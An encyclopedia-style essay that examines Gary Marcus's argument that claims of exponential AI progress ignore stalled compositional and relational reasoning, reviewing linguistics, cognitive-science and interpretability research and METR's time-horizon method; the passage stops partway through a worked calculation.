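# Claims of exponential AI progress and performance on compositional reasoning

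## The claim and the argument behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly by most published measures. Some cognitive scientists, the best known being Gary Marcus, accept much of that record but deny that it amounts to progress toward general intelligence. They argue that AI systems have improved little or not at all at combining parts into structured wholes, an ability researchers call compositional reasoning. A system with this weakness can draw red cubes and blue cubes but may put the blue one on top when the user asked for the red one there. Researchers often discuss compositional reasoning together with relational reasoning, which means inferring something from how several things relate to one another.

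The general intelligence at issue is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Definitions vary; Fortune (2022) described it as AI that could perform most economically useful tasks at least as well as people. In an October 2025 lecture at the Royal Society, quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Marcus estimated that society had bet about a trillion dollars on AGI being close.

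### The systems and the tests

Language models, such as those used in ChatGPT, are neural networks trained on enormous quantities of text to predict the next fragment of a text from what comes before it. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts a little at a time until the network's predictions fit the example texts. By predicting one fragment after another, a language model can produce a sentence, an essay or a computer program.

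An image generator is trained on captioned images and produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen, both from spring 2022, set off much of the present dispute. In *Horse rides astronaut* (May 2022), Marcus objected that such systems treat a prompt as a string of words, without working out its grammatical structure. He thought it was wishful thinking to expect them to fully capture who does what to whom.

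A reasoning model is a language model further trained to write out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked one such model, the Chinese DeepSeek-R1, to draw hybrids such as a dog-shark or a tree-rocket using only keyboard characters. They expected longer chains of steps than for single objects, because the model would draft the dog, draft the shark and then merge the two, but the chains were often shorter. The experiment covered only six hybrids and one older model, so it is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, but it gives a fair idea of what researchers look for when they test whether a model can combine parts into a whole.

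A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, checks and repeated attempts. Infobae's column *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) compares the model to an expert locked in a room who can only pass slips of paper under the door. The harness is the program outside that reads each slip, carries out the errand and selects what information to pass back. Model and harness together make an agent. Harnesses can be large. Claude Code, the harness for the AI company Anthropic's programming assistant, had more than 500,000 lines of code when the company accidentally published it in March 2026. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model requests an action and the program executes it.

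A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI systems. In *Import AI 469*, Clark (2026) describes a benchmark of games in seven tiers of difficulty. Its makers have released 21 of the games and held back the rest, a common precaution against test items appearing in models' training data. Clark reports that two Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Fable 5, had the best overall results "with Claude Code", so the scores reflect each model combined with a harness.

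### Where the claim comes from

Marcus is a professor emeritus at New York University who built an AI company and sold it to Uber. His recent essays on the subject began with *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus on March 10, 2022. All the systems described above use deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers.

The broad version of the claim followed on June 6, 2022, in Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*. Marcus granted that synthetic images looked more and more realistic and that speech recognition often worked in noisy places. But the field, he wrote, was stuck on "precisely the same challenges" that he and other academics had been pointing out for years. He named reliability and the handling of unusual circumstances. Compositionality does not appear there under its own name, although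 several of his examples turn on it. One was a Tesla on autopilot that drove straight toward a worker carrying a stop sign and slowed only when the human driver intervened. On Marcus's diagnosis the car's software could recognize people, and could recognize stop signs in their usual places, and failed on the combination. (The wording has softened since. Scientific American first ran the essay with human-level AI "light-years away"; the text now online has "likely decades".)

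In *Happy Groundhog Day, The AI Edition*, published on February 2, 2023, Marcus wrote that neural networks in the early 1990s had struggled with compositionality, abstraction and silly errors, and he thought all of these problems were still serious. Deep learning had made "amazing progress, on other dimensions" without solving the problems that he and others had considered essential thirty years before. He also explained that by a wall he meant a field repeatedly trying and failing to do the same thing, even if it succeeds at other things. By that definition, a field can make rapid progress and still hit a wall, so in his view people who cite rapid progress against him are not contradicting his claim.

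Marcus's most direct statement dates from early 2024. After Google's Gemini and an image tool running on DALL-E 3 had trouble with new horse-and-astronaut prompts, he concluded in *Horse rides Astronaut, redux* that the field had progressed in some ways, but not in factuality or compositionality. A few weeks later, on the second anniversary of the Nautilus essay, he wrote of "obvious and immense progress" in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, but said the obstacles to general intelligence remained.

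A claim that compositionality in particular has not improved would be much easier to disprove than a broad claim about reliability in unusual circumstances. Researchers have built tests of compositionality and can compare the scores from year to year, whereas however reliable a system becomes, one can always find a more unusual circumstance to try.

Marcus expected the trouble to persist before any of these systems existed. In *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview with Hoffmann, he described an experiment he reported in 1998. He trained small networks to return whatever binary number they received, using only even numbers. The networks handled some new even numbers correctly but failed systematically on odd ones. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the training never required a 1 in the last place. To a person, the rule "copy the input" covers both cases. Marcus concluded that such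 networks do well on inputs that fall between their training examples and badly on inputs beyond them, and he holds that today's far larger networks have the same limit.

### The argument in four premises

Marcus makes the case in pieces, over many essays and interviews. Put together, the pieces give this argument:

1. Companies and forecasters claim that AI progress is general and exponential.
2. Compositional and relational reasoning is central to intelligence.
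3. Performance on tests of compositional and relational reasoning has not changed.
4. If performance on those tests has not changed, then the gains that other tests record do not show progress toward general intelligence.

It follows that the claims in premise 1 go beyond the evidence for them.

Premise 1 is about what other people say, and there are many examples. Marcus's own, from 2022, include a DeepMind executive's announcement that "the game is over" in the quest for AGI. More recently METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has argued that AI capabilities have grown exponentially since 2019, meaning that they multiply by a constant factor over each equal period. METR measures the length of task that a system can complete, and *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* disputes that this growth is exponential. Fast progress need not be general, since one ability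 could double every year while the others stood still. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, made a more general claim when he wrote that most graphs of AI ability have the same curve as METR's, a remark quoted by a critic in Splained's *Large language models are not improving exponentially*. The forecasters whose views Williams (2026) sets out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* go furthest. They predict that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and that soon afterward it will far exceed the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task.

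Some people covered by premise 1 make a weaker claim. In spring 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman put himself at "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI, as R&D World reported, but he added that the AGI he expected within a couple of years would still be "jagged", meaning very strong at some tasks and oddly weak at others. People who hold that view already expect some silly failures, so a new one will not trouble them much.

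Marcus supports premise 2 mainly with linguistics. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, another essay from 2022, he described compositionality as understanding how sentences are put together out of their parts, and he placed it "at the very core of how language works", a view he thinks most linguists share. The argument needs a stronger thesis, which appears in the Groundhog Day essay. There Marcus wrote that anyone who expects AGI without a solution to compositionality, abstraction and the type-token distinction (the difference between a kind of thing, such as dogs, and one particular dog) is fooling themselves. This thesis concerns intelligence as a whole, so it doesn't follow from the claim about language without a further step.

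Premise 4 is the oldest part of the argument. Marcus wrote of deep learning in The New Yorker in 2012 that a better ladder does not necessarily get you to the moon. Progress can be real and measurable without being a step toward the goal. *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, February 2026) applies this idea to benchmarks, arguing that people who announce that AGI has arrived mistake high scores, which developers can often game, for flexibility in the real world. Marcus made a similar point on October 7, 2026, a day after OpenAI released a broad range of new mathematical results from an unreleased model. He wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that the system could be a legitimate step toward AGI or a clever use of synthetic training data and Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, "with no generality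 whatsoever". OpenAI had published too little about its procedure for him to tell which.

Under premise 4, even a result as large as new mathematics is no evidence of generality, at least until someone shows that the method carries over to other fields. As for what would count, Marcus told Hoffmann that he would be genuinely impressed by an AI system that could watch a new film that wasn't in its training data and answer questions about why the characters act as they do or why a line is funny. He first proposed that test in 2014.

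The conclusion is narrower than the titles of some of these essays suggest. The four premises are compatible with exponential growth in some measure of AI ability and with AGI being possible. In *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* (2025), Marcus listed among his core beliefs that AGI is achievable. He doubts that language models will achieve it, and he would combine neural networks with the older kind of AI that works by explicit rules and symbols.

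### No change, or change that is patchy

Premise 3 has a strong and a weak version. The strong version, which is the one in the list, is that performance has not changed. Marcus's verdict of early 2024 is an example. The weak version is that performance has changed but is still unreliable, because a system can succeed on one combination and fail on the next. Marcus defended the weak version in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* in July 2025, after the blogger Scott Alexander won a bet that image generators would manage a certain set of prompts. Marcus granted that the field had made some progress and that GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, did markedly better than DALL-E 2. But he denied that it had mastered compositionality, and he found half a dozen clear failures in under an hour.

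The strong and weak forms have coexisted in Marcus's writing from near the start, which doesn't quite fit a retreat from the strong form to the weak one as systems improved. In June 2022, in a reply that Alexander quoted on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Marcus already accepted that the probability of a correct answer on any given example had gone up between GPT-2 and GPT-3, two successive OpenAI language models. But he saw no reason to believe that the underlying problem, the lack of "cognitive models of the world", had gone away.

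Different evidence would refute the strong and weak forms. A clear and lasting rise on one sound test of compositional reasoning, with items that were not in the systems' training data, is enough to refute the strong form as a general statement. The weak form is consistent with any number of such rises as long as failures on new combinations stay common. Refuting it would require high scores that hold up when the combinations change, or evidence that skeptics looking for simple failures can no longer find them. Marcus predicted that clear counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

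A defender who retreats to the weak form, however, needs a more demanding premise 4. The current one begins "if performance has not changed", so it does not apply when performance has changed somewhat. A replacement might say that gains do not show progress toward general intelligence unless compositional reasoning has become reliable. That is much harder to defend, because abilities often improve for a long time before they become reliable. Alexander pressed this point on Astral Codex Ten in the same 2022 exchange. He imagined an ideal benchmark of every reasoning problem one might put to a human, on which GPT-2 gets 20% right and GPT-3 gets 40%, and asked why a later model should not reach 100%. As he understands Marcus, the errors reveal a missing component, and even a model that got every answer right would be doing something like looking them up in a giant table. If so, the claim is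 about how the system works internally, and test scores are only indirect evidence about it.

In *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) independently reach a similar position about image generators. They conclude that neither current fixes nor simple scaling (more data, more computing power and larger models) can close the compositional gap. Their claim is about what the present method can achieve, so it is compatible with scores that rise for a time and then stall.

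Premise 3 also doesn't specify whether it is about a model alone or a model combined with other software. According to Infobae, Marcus maintains that since late 2023 the companies have surrounded their models with conventional programming, and that this amounts to the mixture of networks and symbols he had recommended in 2022, though nobody wants to admit it. If a model fails a test of compositional reasoning on its own but passes with such programming added, someone who asks what AI can do will say that performance has improved. Marcus can reply that the network itself has not improved and that the result supports his view.

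## What compositional and relational reasoning are, and whether they are central to intelligence

Premise 2 is that compositional and relational reasoning is central to intelligence. Judging this premise requires care with the two terms, because researchers use them for several abilities that do not always occur together.

### The terms

A language is compositional if the meanings of an expression's parts and the way they combine determine the meaning of the whole. *Compositionality* (Nefdt and Potts, 2024) illustrates this property with the sentence "the kitten sleeps quietly". The meanings of "the" and "kitten" combine to give the meaning of "the kitten", those of "sleeps" and "quietly" give the meaning of "sleeps quietly", and the two phrases together give the meaning of the sentence. Someone who has never come across the sentence can therefore work out what it means.

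Compositionality in this sense is a property of languages, and it is less obvious what would make a speaker or a machine compositional. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) add in *Compositionality decomposed* that the principle alone rules out almost nothing. A dictionary that listed every sentence with its meaning would technically satisfy it, because each whole sentence would count as a single part. So a test of compositional ability has to specify which parts and rules the system should use.

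Systematicity is a property of language users. Someone who can think or understand "A loves B" can also think or understand "B loves A". *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) gives the example that anyone who understands a sentence in which an octopus ate a fish will also understand one in which the fish ate the octopus.

Compositional generalization is the ability to correctly handle combinations that never occurred in training but whose parts did. *Compositional Generalization with Grounded Language Models* (2024) explains that researchers test for it by training a neural network on some combinations of a set of items and testing it on others. For example, the training data might include "brown dog" and "black cat" but never "brown cat". Such a test is hard to run on today's language models because their training text probably already contains most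 of the combinations. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) give this as one reason the older tests suit current models poorly in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*.

Binding means attaching the right property or role to the right object. *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) gives an example of how it can fail. Suppose a system has stored that John and Tom each love someone, and that Mary and Wendy are each loved by someone. Every item is correct, but the system cannot tell whether John loves Mary or Wendy. An image generator fails in the same way if it represents two cubes and two colors but not which color belongs to which cube. Binding can fail even when the combination is familiar.

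Relational reasoning adds a step of inference. If John is taller than Mary and Mary is taller than Sue, then John is taller than Sue. This conclusion requires both statements, and a system could bind every name to its proper role in each statement and still fail to combine them.

### Passing one test and failing another

Hupkes and colleagues wanted to test different abilities separately, so they invented a small language of text-editing commands with no idioms or irregular meanings. The command "repeat A B C" calls for the output A B C A B C. For "echo remove_first D K , E F", a network has to drop the first of the two strings and then double the last letter of what remains, which gives E F F. They trained three types of neural network on such commands: a recurrent network, which processes symbols one at a time; a convolutional network, which combines neighboring symbols; and a Transformer,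 the type behind today's language models. The table gives the results on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | What is new in the test | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commands | New commands of the same kind as in training | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Systematicity | Two operations that never stood side by side in training | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Productivity | More operations in one command than in any training command | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
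| Substitutivity | A synonym in place of a familiar operation | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Substitutivity, harder version | A synonym that occurred in training only in very simple commands | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Localism | The network has to work out the parts one at a time | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Overgeneralization | Exceptions to a rule | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The scores measure different things. For substitutivity and localism, they measure how often a network gave the same output in two versions of a task, whether or not that output was correct. For overgeneralization, they measure how far a network applied the general rule to cases that were exceptions in the training data, as children do when they say "goed" instead of "went". Hupkes and colleagues count this mistake as a sign that the network has learned a rule.

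For the systematicity test, they kept four pairs of operations apart in training, though each operation still occurred in other commands. The Transformer's score fell from 0.92 to 0.72, and it was only 0.53 for the hardest pair. The drop surprised them, because a high score on ordinary commands seemed to require the same recombination that the network was getting wrong. The network may have learned pairs that were common in training as single units. If it treats "repeat copy" as one operation, for example, that doesn't help it with a pair it has never seen. The localism test fits this explanation, since the Transformer produced its usual answer only 54% of the time when it had to process the parts of a command one at a time.

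A network has more chances to make a mistake on a long command, even if it has seen many long commands in training. To separate this from the problem of extending a rule, Hupkes and colleagues trained networks on commands with up to eight operations, tested them on commands with nine or more, and compared them with networks that had seen long commands in training. At almost every length, the networks trained without long commands did worse. So extending a rule past the lengths in the training data is a separate ability from following a long instruction. Reversing the roles of the octopus and the fish requires neither, since the sentence stays the same length.

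*Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) makes a similar distinction. It reviews evidence that networks could handle subtle points of grammar in sentences they had never seen, but that they showed no convincing sign of combining meanings by rule.

Hupkes and colleagues meant their figures to illustrate the tests, and they warn that different training settings might change them. But Dhar and colleagues found a similar unevenness in language models trained on ordinary text. They adapted three of the tests to adjectives and nouns. In the substitutivity test, a runner who set a new record set a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief. In the systematicity test, a red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. In the overgeneralization test, a trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat is not. One version of CodeLLaMA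 got 96% of the overgeneralization items right but scored only 33 out of 100 on systematicity. The models were small and some years old, so the scores don't show how well current models would do. They do show that "compositional ability" is too coarse a label for a claim about progress, and that anyone who says it has stood still needs to specify which ability they mean.

### How many things at once

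Relational reasoning varies in complexity, and Halford and colleagues proposed a way to measure it. A task's relational complexity is the smallest number of independent things a reasoner must hold in mind at once to apply the relation. "Bigger than" relates two things, so it is binary. Speed, distance and time form a ternary relation, because knowing what happens to speed when the distance doubles also requires knowing what happens to the time. A proportion such as a/b = c/d relates four terms.

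Halford and colleagues rate a task's complexity by its most complex step, under the least demanding strategy that people have for the task, so the number of steps does not matter. Counting the peas in a box, for example, takes many steps, but each is easy. People reduce complexity by chunking, which means treating several things as one. A driver reads a speedometer as a single number and ignores distance and time, but cannot use the relations inside that chunk without unpacking it.

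To find the complexity of a relation, Halford and colleagues test whether it can be split into simpler relations and rebuilt from them. Suppose John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. These facts relate people, games and places, but they can be split into two binary relations because each game was played in only one place. Suppose Mark also played soccer at the school. Splitting the facts into who played what and who played where, then recombining them, now gives the false result that John played soccer at the school. No other split works either, so the relation is ternary. By the same test, the inference about John, Mary and Sue is ternary, although each of its statements relates only two people.

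Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used reasoning test, provide a visual example. The solver sees a grid of figures with one missing and chooses the figure that belongs in the gap. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026), which introduces a benchmark built on relational complexity, works through three such grids:

- At complexity 1, there is no rule along the rows or columns. The solver keeps one template in mind, such as a solid upright triangle, and goes through the candidates until one matches.
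- At complexity 2, a rule runs along the rows or the columns, and either will do. The figures include a semicircle that changes orientation. The solver keeps in mind its orientation in the two known cells of one line and works out the third from them.
- At complexity 4, the missing figure must satisfy a row rule and a column rule at the same time. The solver has to keep in mind two known cells from the row and two from the column, because neither pair settles the answer alone.

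These counts include only the known cells. Halford and colleagues would also count the answer, as they do when they call the addition of two numbers a ternary relation between the numbers and their sum. That would raise the counts for the second and third grids by one each, so the benchmark's levels do not exactly match the limits psychologists report for people.

Relational complexity also leaves out how hard it is to identify the things being related, which the REL benchmark calls operand complexity. For example, checking whether a set of molecules all have the same chemical formula and finding the largest structure they share both have a relational complexity of 2. A solver can do either task by comparing the molecules one by one. The first only requires counting atoms, but each comparison in the second is much harder. A model that fails the second task may therefore have trouble with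 chemistry rather than with relations.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The best-known argument that a mind needs compositional structure dates from 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn directed it against connectionism, the theory that the mind is a neural network. They began by observing that any native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English from a phrase book might be able to say only one of these.

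Fodor and Pylyshyn then extended the point to thought. Understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, so people who can understand both sentences can think both thoughts. The abilities to think these thoughts also occur together, and a theory of the mind should explain why.

Their explanation was that thoughts, like sentences, have parts. The thought that John loves the girl has the same parts as the thought that the girl loves John, arranged differently, and each part means the same thing in both. A mind that works with such structured symbols can think both thoughts once it has the parts and the rule for combining them.

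A neural network, as they understood it, offers no such guarantee. A network could have a unit for "John loves the girl" and no unit for the reverse. Separate units for "John as lover" and "the girl as loved" would not help, because nothing links the unit for John as lover to any unit for John as loved. They concluded that the mind is not, in its basic design, a connectionist network. A network might still implement a system of symbols, as a computer's circuits implement a program, but then the explanation would lie in the symbols.

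The argument needs only the claim that human thought is systematic. It does not require that people can understand infinitely many sentences, which is hard to prove because human lives are finite. *Systematicity* provides some experimental support for the claim that thought is systematic, with psychological data in which people generalized purely on the basis of structure. In simulations, two common types of network did not generalize to the same degree, but a tensor network did.

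Tensor networks grew out of a reply by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. He argued that a network can spread a structured thought over many units and still keep track of its parts. His method, from *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, represents each thing and each role as a list of numbers, multiplies each thing by its role, and adds the results. Suppose John is (1, 2), Mary is (3, 1), the role of lover is (1, 0) and the role of loved is (0, 1). Multiplying each of John's numbers by each number of the lover role gives a small grid with the rows (1, 0) and (2, 0). Mary in the loved role gives (0, 3) and (0, 1). Adding the two grids gives (1, 3) and (2, 1), which represents "John loves Mary". "Mary loves John" has the same people and roles but gives a different grid, with the rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). Multiplying the "John loves Mary" grid by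 the lover role returns (1, 2), which is John.

This simple version has the problem with two couples described earlier, because once Tom and Wendy are in the sum, it no longer shows who loves whom. Halford and colleagues avoid the problem by multiplying the relation and all its members together, but the number of units needed then grows quickly with each added member. With lists of ten numbers, a binary relation needs 1,000 units and a quaternary relation needs 100,000. They suggest that this growth helps explain why people find relations with more members harder.

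Fodor and his allies objected that John is not literally present in the sum in the way that the word "John" is present in a sentence, so he cannot help cause what the network does next. *Systematicity redux* describes the dilemma they posed for connectionists. If networks cannot explain systematic thought, connectionism fails as a theory of the mind's design. If networks explain it by implementing structured symbols, connectionism is no alternative to the theory Fodor and Pylyshyn already held.

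That is a serious problem for a theory of the human mind, but it matters much less for premise 2, because a network that implements structured symbols has the ability in question, whichever theory explains it. The 1988 argument therefore supports the claim that general intelligence requires systematic thought, but it cannot show that a trained network will lack systematic thought.

Another reply is that a network might become systematic through training even if its design does not guarantee it. The design of the human brain does not guarantee that people can read, yet most adults read reliably because they have learned to. Symbols do not fully guarantee systematicity either, since a programmer could easily write a symbolic program that accepts "John loves the girl" and rejects "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that abilities acquired piecemeal ought to have gaps, and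 that human language has none of this kind. The small Transformer that Hupkes and colleagues trained did have such gaps, but a much larger network would have to be tested to find out whether it does too.

### What researchers have found inside language models

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, looked inside two models, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, for the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought neural networks would lack. They gave the models short texts about several people. In one, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The model then had to complete the comparison "as Sean is to Perm, so Jose is to...". To find the answer, Berlin, the model must combine the right person with the right relation.

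Dai and colleagues numbered the people and the relations in order of appearance, so Berlin was person 2, relation 2. They then examined the activations, the numbers a model computes for each word in a text. A simple statistical method could recover the person and relation numbers almost perfectly from the activation for "Berlin" in a middle layer. When the researchers plotted the activations for many such words, the points formed a grid, with people along one direction and relations along the other.

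A pattern like this might be present without affecting the model's answers, so the researchers altered it. Shifting an activation by one step in the relation direction made the original answer less likely and the answer from the neighboring cell more likely. Disturbing activations along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them in random directions had little or no effect. The grid also remained when the researchers left out some facts or changed the order of later ones.

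This bears directly on the 1988 argument because, in the grid, the cell for where Jose lives shares a coordinate with the cell for where Jose was born. Separate units for "John as lover" and "John as loved" would lack such a link. Changing one coordinate also changes the answer predictably, so the parts have causal effects. But the grid is closer to a table of facts than to a full language of thought. Dai and colleagues used synthetic texts and small models, and they did not establish how a model builds the grid or what other methods it uses.

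Kobrosly (2026), in *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers*, studied relations with more members, in Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters. Three words in a model's space of activations can form a left-handed or right-handed arrangement, like gloves, and larger groups have a similar property. Kobrosly found that words joined by a relation formed more consistent arrangements than scrambled groups. For relations with three to six members, the effect was strongest when he measured groups of the same size as the relation. In the two larger models, he also used pairs of prompts with the same layout but different YES and NO entries, which called for different answers. When he changed the shape of the arrangement in one prompt to match the other, the model's output shifted toward the other prompt's answer. Moving the whole group without changing its shape, or adding an equal amount of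 noise, had almost no effect.

Structure of this kind does not ensure good performance. Dhar and colleagues could read information about adjectives and nouns from the activations of every model they tested, with better than chance accuracy, yet the models' answers were erratic. On the test with the alleged thief, one version of LLaMA2 scored 78 out of 100, while a version with extra training in following instructions scored 18. Dhar and colleagues did not alter the activations, so they cannot tell whether the models used the information. Still, the result is a reason for caution about treating a wrong answer as evidence that a model lacks the structure needed for a right one.

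The opposite inference is risky too. Nefdt and Potts distinguish between a system that computes a phrase's meaning from its parts and one that only behaves as if it does. People may only appear to compute the meaning of a familiar phrase such as "better late than never", because they can remember it. Nefdt and Potts think that language models do sometimes compute meanings from parts, and that they learned to do so only by imitating text. If they are right, the method that Marcus doubts can produce at least some of this ability.

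### Whether relations set human thought apart

Marcus's own support for premise 2 came mainly from linguistics, where he placed compositionality at the core of how language works. Most of the field has held that view since the logician Richard Montague gave it its modern form around 1970, but some disagree. Idioms are the usual difficulty. "Pull strings" does not get its meaning from "pull" and "strings" in the ordinary way, but people can also say "pull legal strings", where "legal" modifies "strings" as an adjective normally would. Construction grammarians think that much of language consists of such half-fixed patterns, for example "X takes Y for granted". Nefdt and Potts point out that if they are right, these patterns might be the core of language, with fully compositional phrases at the fringe. That would weaken Marcus's claim about language, but most of premise 2 would still hold,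 because a speaker who uses "X takes Y for granted" still has to keep track of who takes whom for granted.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner made a broader argument in 1983 with a theory of analogy called structure mapping. When people compare an atom to the solar system, they carry over the relation between the objects, with the electron going around the nucleus as a planet goes around the sun. They don't carry over the sun's own features, such as being hot and yellow. According to Gentner, people prefer analogies that carry over a whole system of connected relations, such as one thing's attraction causing another to circle it. Much of science and everyday learning uses analogies of this kind, so someone unable to handle relations would have trouble there too, not just with puzzles.

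In 2008, Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli went further, arguing that the ability to reason about abstract relations, and about relations between relations, is what separates human minds from those of other animals. Animals can learn to tell a display of identical objects from a display of different ones, but the three researchers thought the animals may be responding to how varied the display looks, without any general idea of sameness. In their view, this difference between humans and other animals shows up in nearly every area of thinking.

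Evidence from brain injuries supports the same conclusion. In a commentary on Halford's theory, Holyoak (1998) cited studies of patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The patients did poorly on tasks that required combining two relations, like the problem about John, Mary and Sue, and the impairment was specific to these tasks. So it seems that a person can lose the ability to combine relations while keeping other abilities.

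Fodor and Pylyshyn, however, expected most animals to be systematic. They thought it very unlikely that an animal could learn to choose a picture of a square above a triangle but be unable to learn to choose one of a triangle above a square. If they were right, systematicity in this basic sense is widespread in nature, and a machine that had it might be no closer to human intelligence than a pigeon is. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli describe a more demanding ability, which requires thinking about relations as such. Nefdt and Potts mention that researchers have also looked for compositional structure in birdsong, chimpanzee planning and the gestures of other primates. Premise 2 is therefore most convincing for fairly complex relational reasoning and least convincing for the simple ability to put a red cube on a blue one. That ability may be necessary for general intelligence, but it would be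 a poor measure of how close a system is to having it.

### How well people meet the standard

People also have trouble with relations. Halford and colleagues reviewed studies of memory and attention and concluded that adults can handle about four independent things at once. They also asked 30 academics and graduate students, all used to statistics, what was the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. In an interaction, the effect of one factor depends on others. For example, the importance of an occasion may affect one's choice of restaurant, but only if one has money. Ten said two factors, fourteen said three and six said four.

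*How many variables can humans process?* (2005) describes a direct test. Participants had to interpret graphs of interactions between factors, which are hard to break into smaller problems. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three factors to four, and with five factors people did no better than chance. The University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, reported that their confidence also fell. He warned that workers under pressure may simplify a task and so make the wrong decision. People who make such errors get most details right but miss how those details depend on one another, which is also a common complaint about AI systems.

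Unusual sentences cause similar trouble. Halford and colleagues give the grammatical example "The boy the girl the man saw met slept," which means that the man saw the girl, the girl met the boy and the boy slept. Most readers get lost because they have to assign all three people to their roles at once. Reasoning about days of the week can be just as hard. If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, then tomorrow is Wednesday, but few people see this without working it out in stages.

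Nobody concludes from such failures that people lack compositional or relational reasoning. Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed them to limited memory and attention. People easily understand a long sentence about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat, so they must have the general ability to put clauses inside clauses. They also often do better with more time or a pencil and paper. Defenders of AI systems should be able to give the same explanation, provided that the systems also improve with comparable help.

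On the REL benchmark, models did worse as relational complexity rose, and extra computation did not eliminate the decline. This suggests that their errors were not just due to a lack of working time. But some of REL's algebra problems have a relational complexity of 9, far more than people can hold in mind at once, so a fair comparison would give people paper and time to solve the same problems.

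## What claims of exponential progress measure

Premise 1 attributes claims of exponential growth to companies and forecasters. These claims are most often about the time horizon, METR's estimate of the length of task that an AI system can complete.

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, extended METR's trend in his blog essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He predicted that by mid-2026 models would be able to "autonomously work for full days" (eight working hours). About a year later Ethan Mollick wrote "We are living in an exponential" in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, a post on his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He also drew on evidence from METR, and wrote that the amount of human work an AI could do had doubled eight times since the release of GPT-4, from about four minutes to 17 hours.

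Whether Schrittwieser's prediction came true depends on how often a model must succeed to count as able to work a full day. The prediction was too cautious if half the time is enough. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives its time horizon as 12 hours. This is the length of task at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR measured in May, reached only about four hours at 80% success, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, so the prediction failed by that standard.

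### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as a two-hour task.

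METR then combines a model with a harness and has it attempt each task six times. Next it fits a curve that predicts the probability p of success from the human time t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. METR chooses h and β to match the model's record of successes and failures. If a task's human time t equals h, the difference of the logarithms is 0, and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

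Finally, METR plots log h against each model's release date and draws a straight line through the leading models. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. In January 2026, METR reported a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

A "time horizon" measures how long tasks take people, but the name misleads many readers into thinking it measures how long an AI system works. The systems usually finish much faster than people do. Doing many short tasks does not give a system a long horizon, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's human testers are also new to each task, as a freelancer would be, so an eight-hour horizon does not cover everything an experienced employee does in a day.

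### From half the time to nearly always

With two points on the curve, one can work out the rest. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours (870 minutes) at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%. Rearranging the formula gives log(p/(1 − p)) = β(log h − log t), and the calculation runs as follows:

- At 80% success, p/(1 − p) is 4. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and the logarithm of 870/63 is 2.63, so β is 1.39/2.63, or about 0.53.
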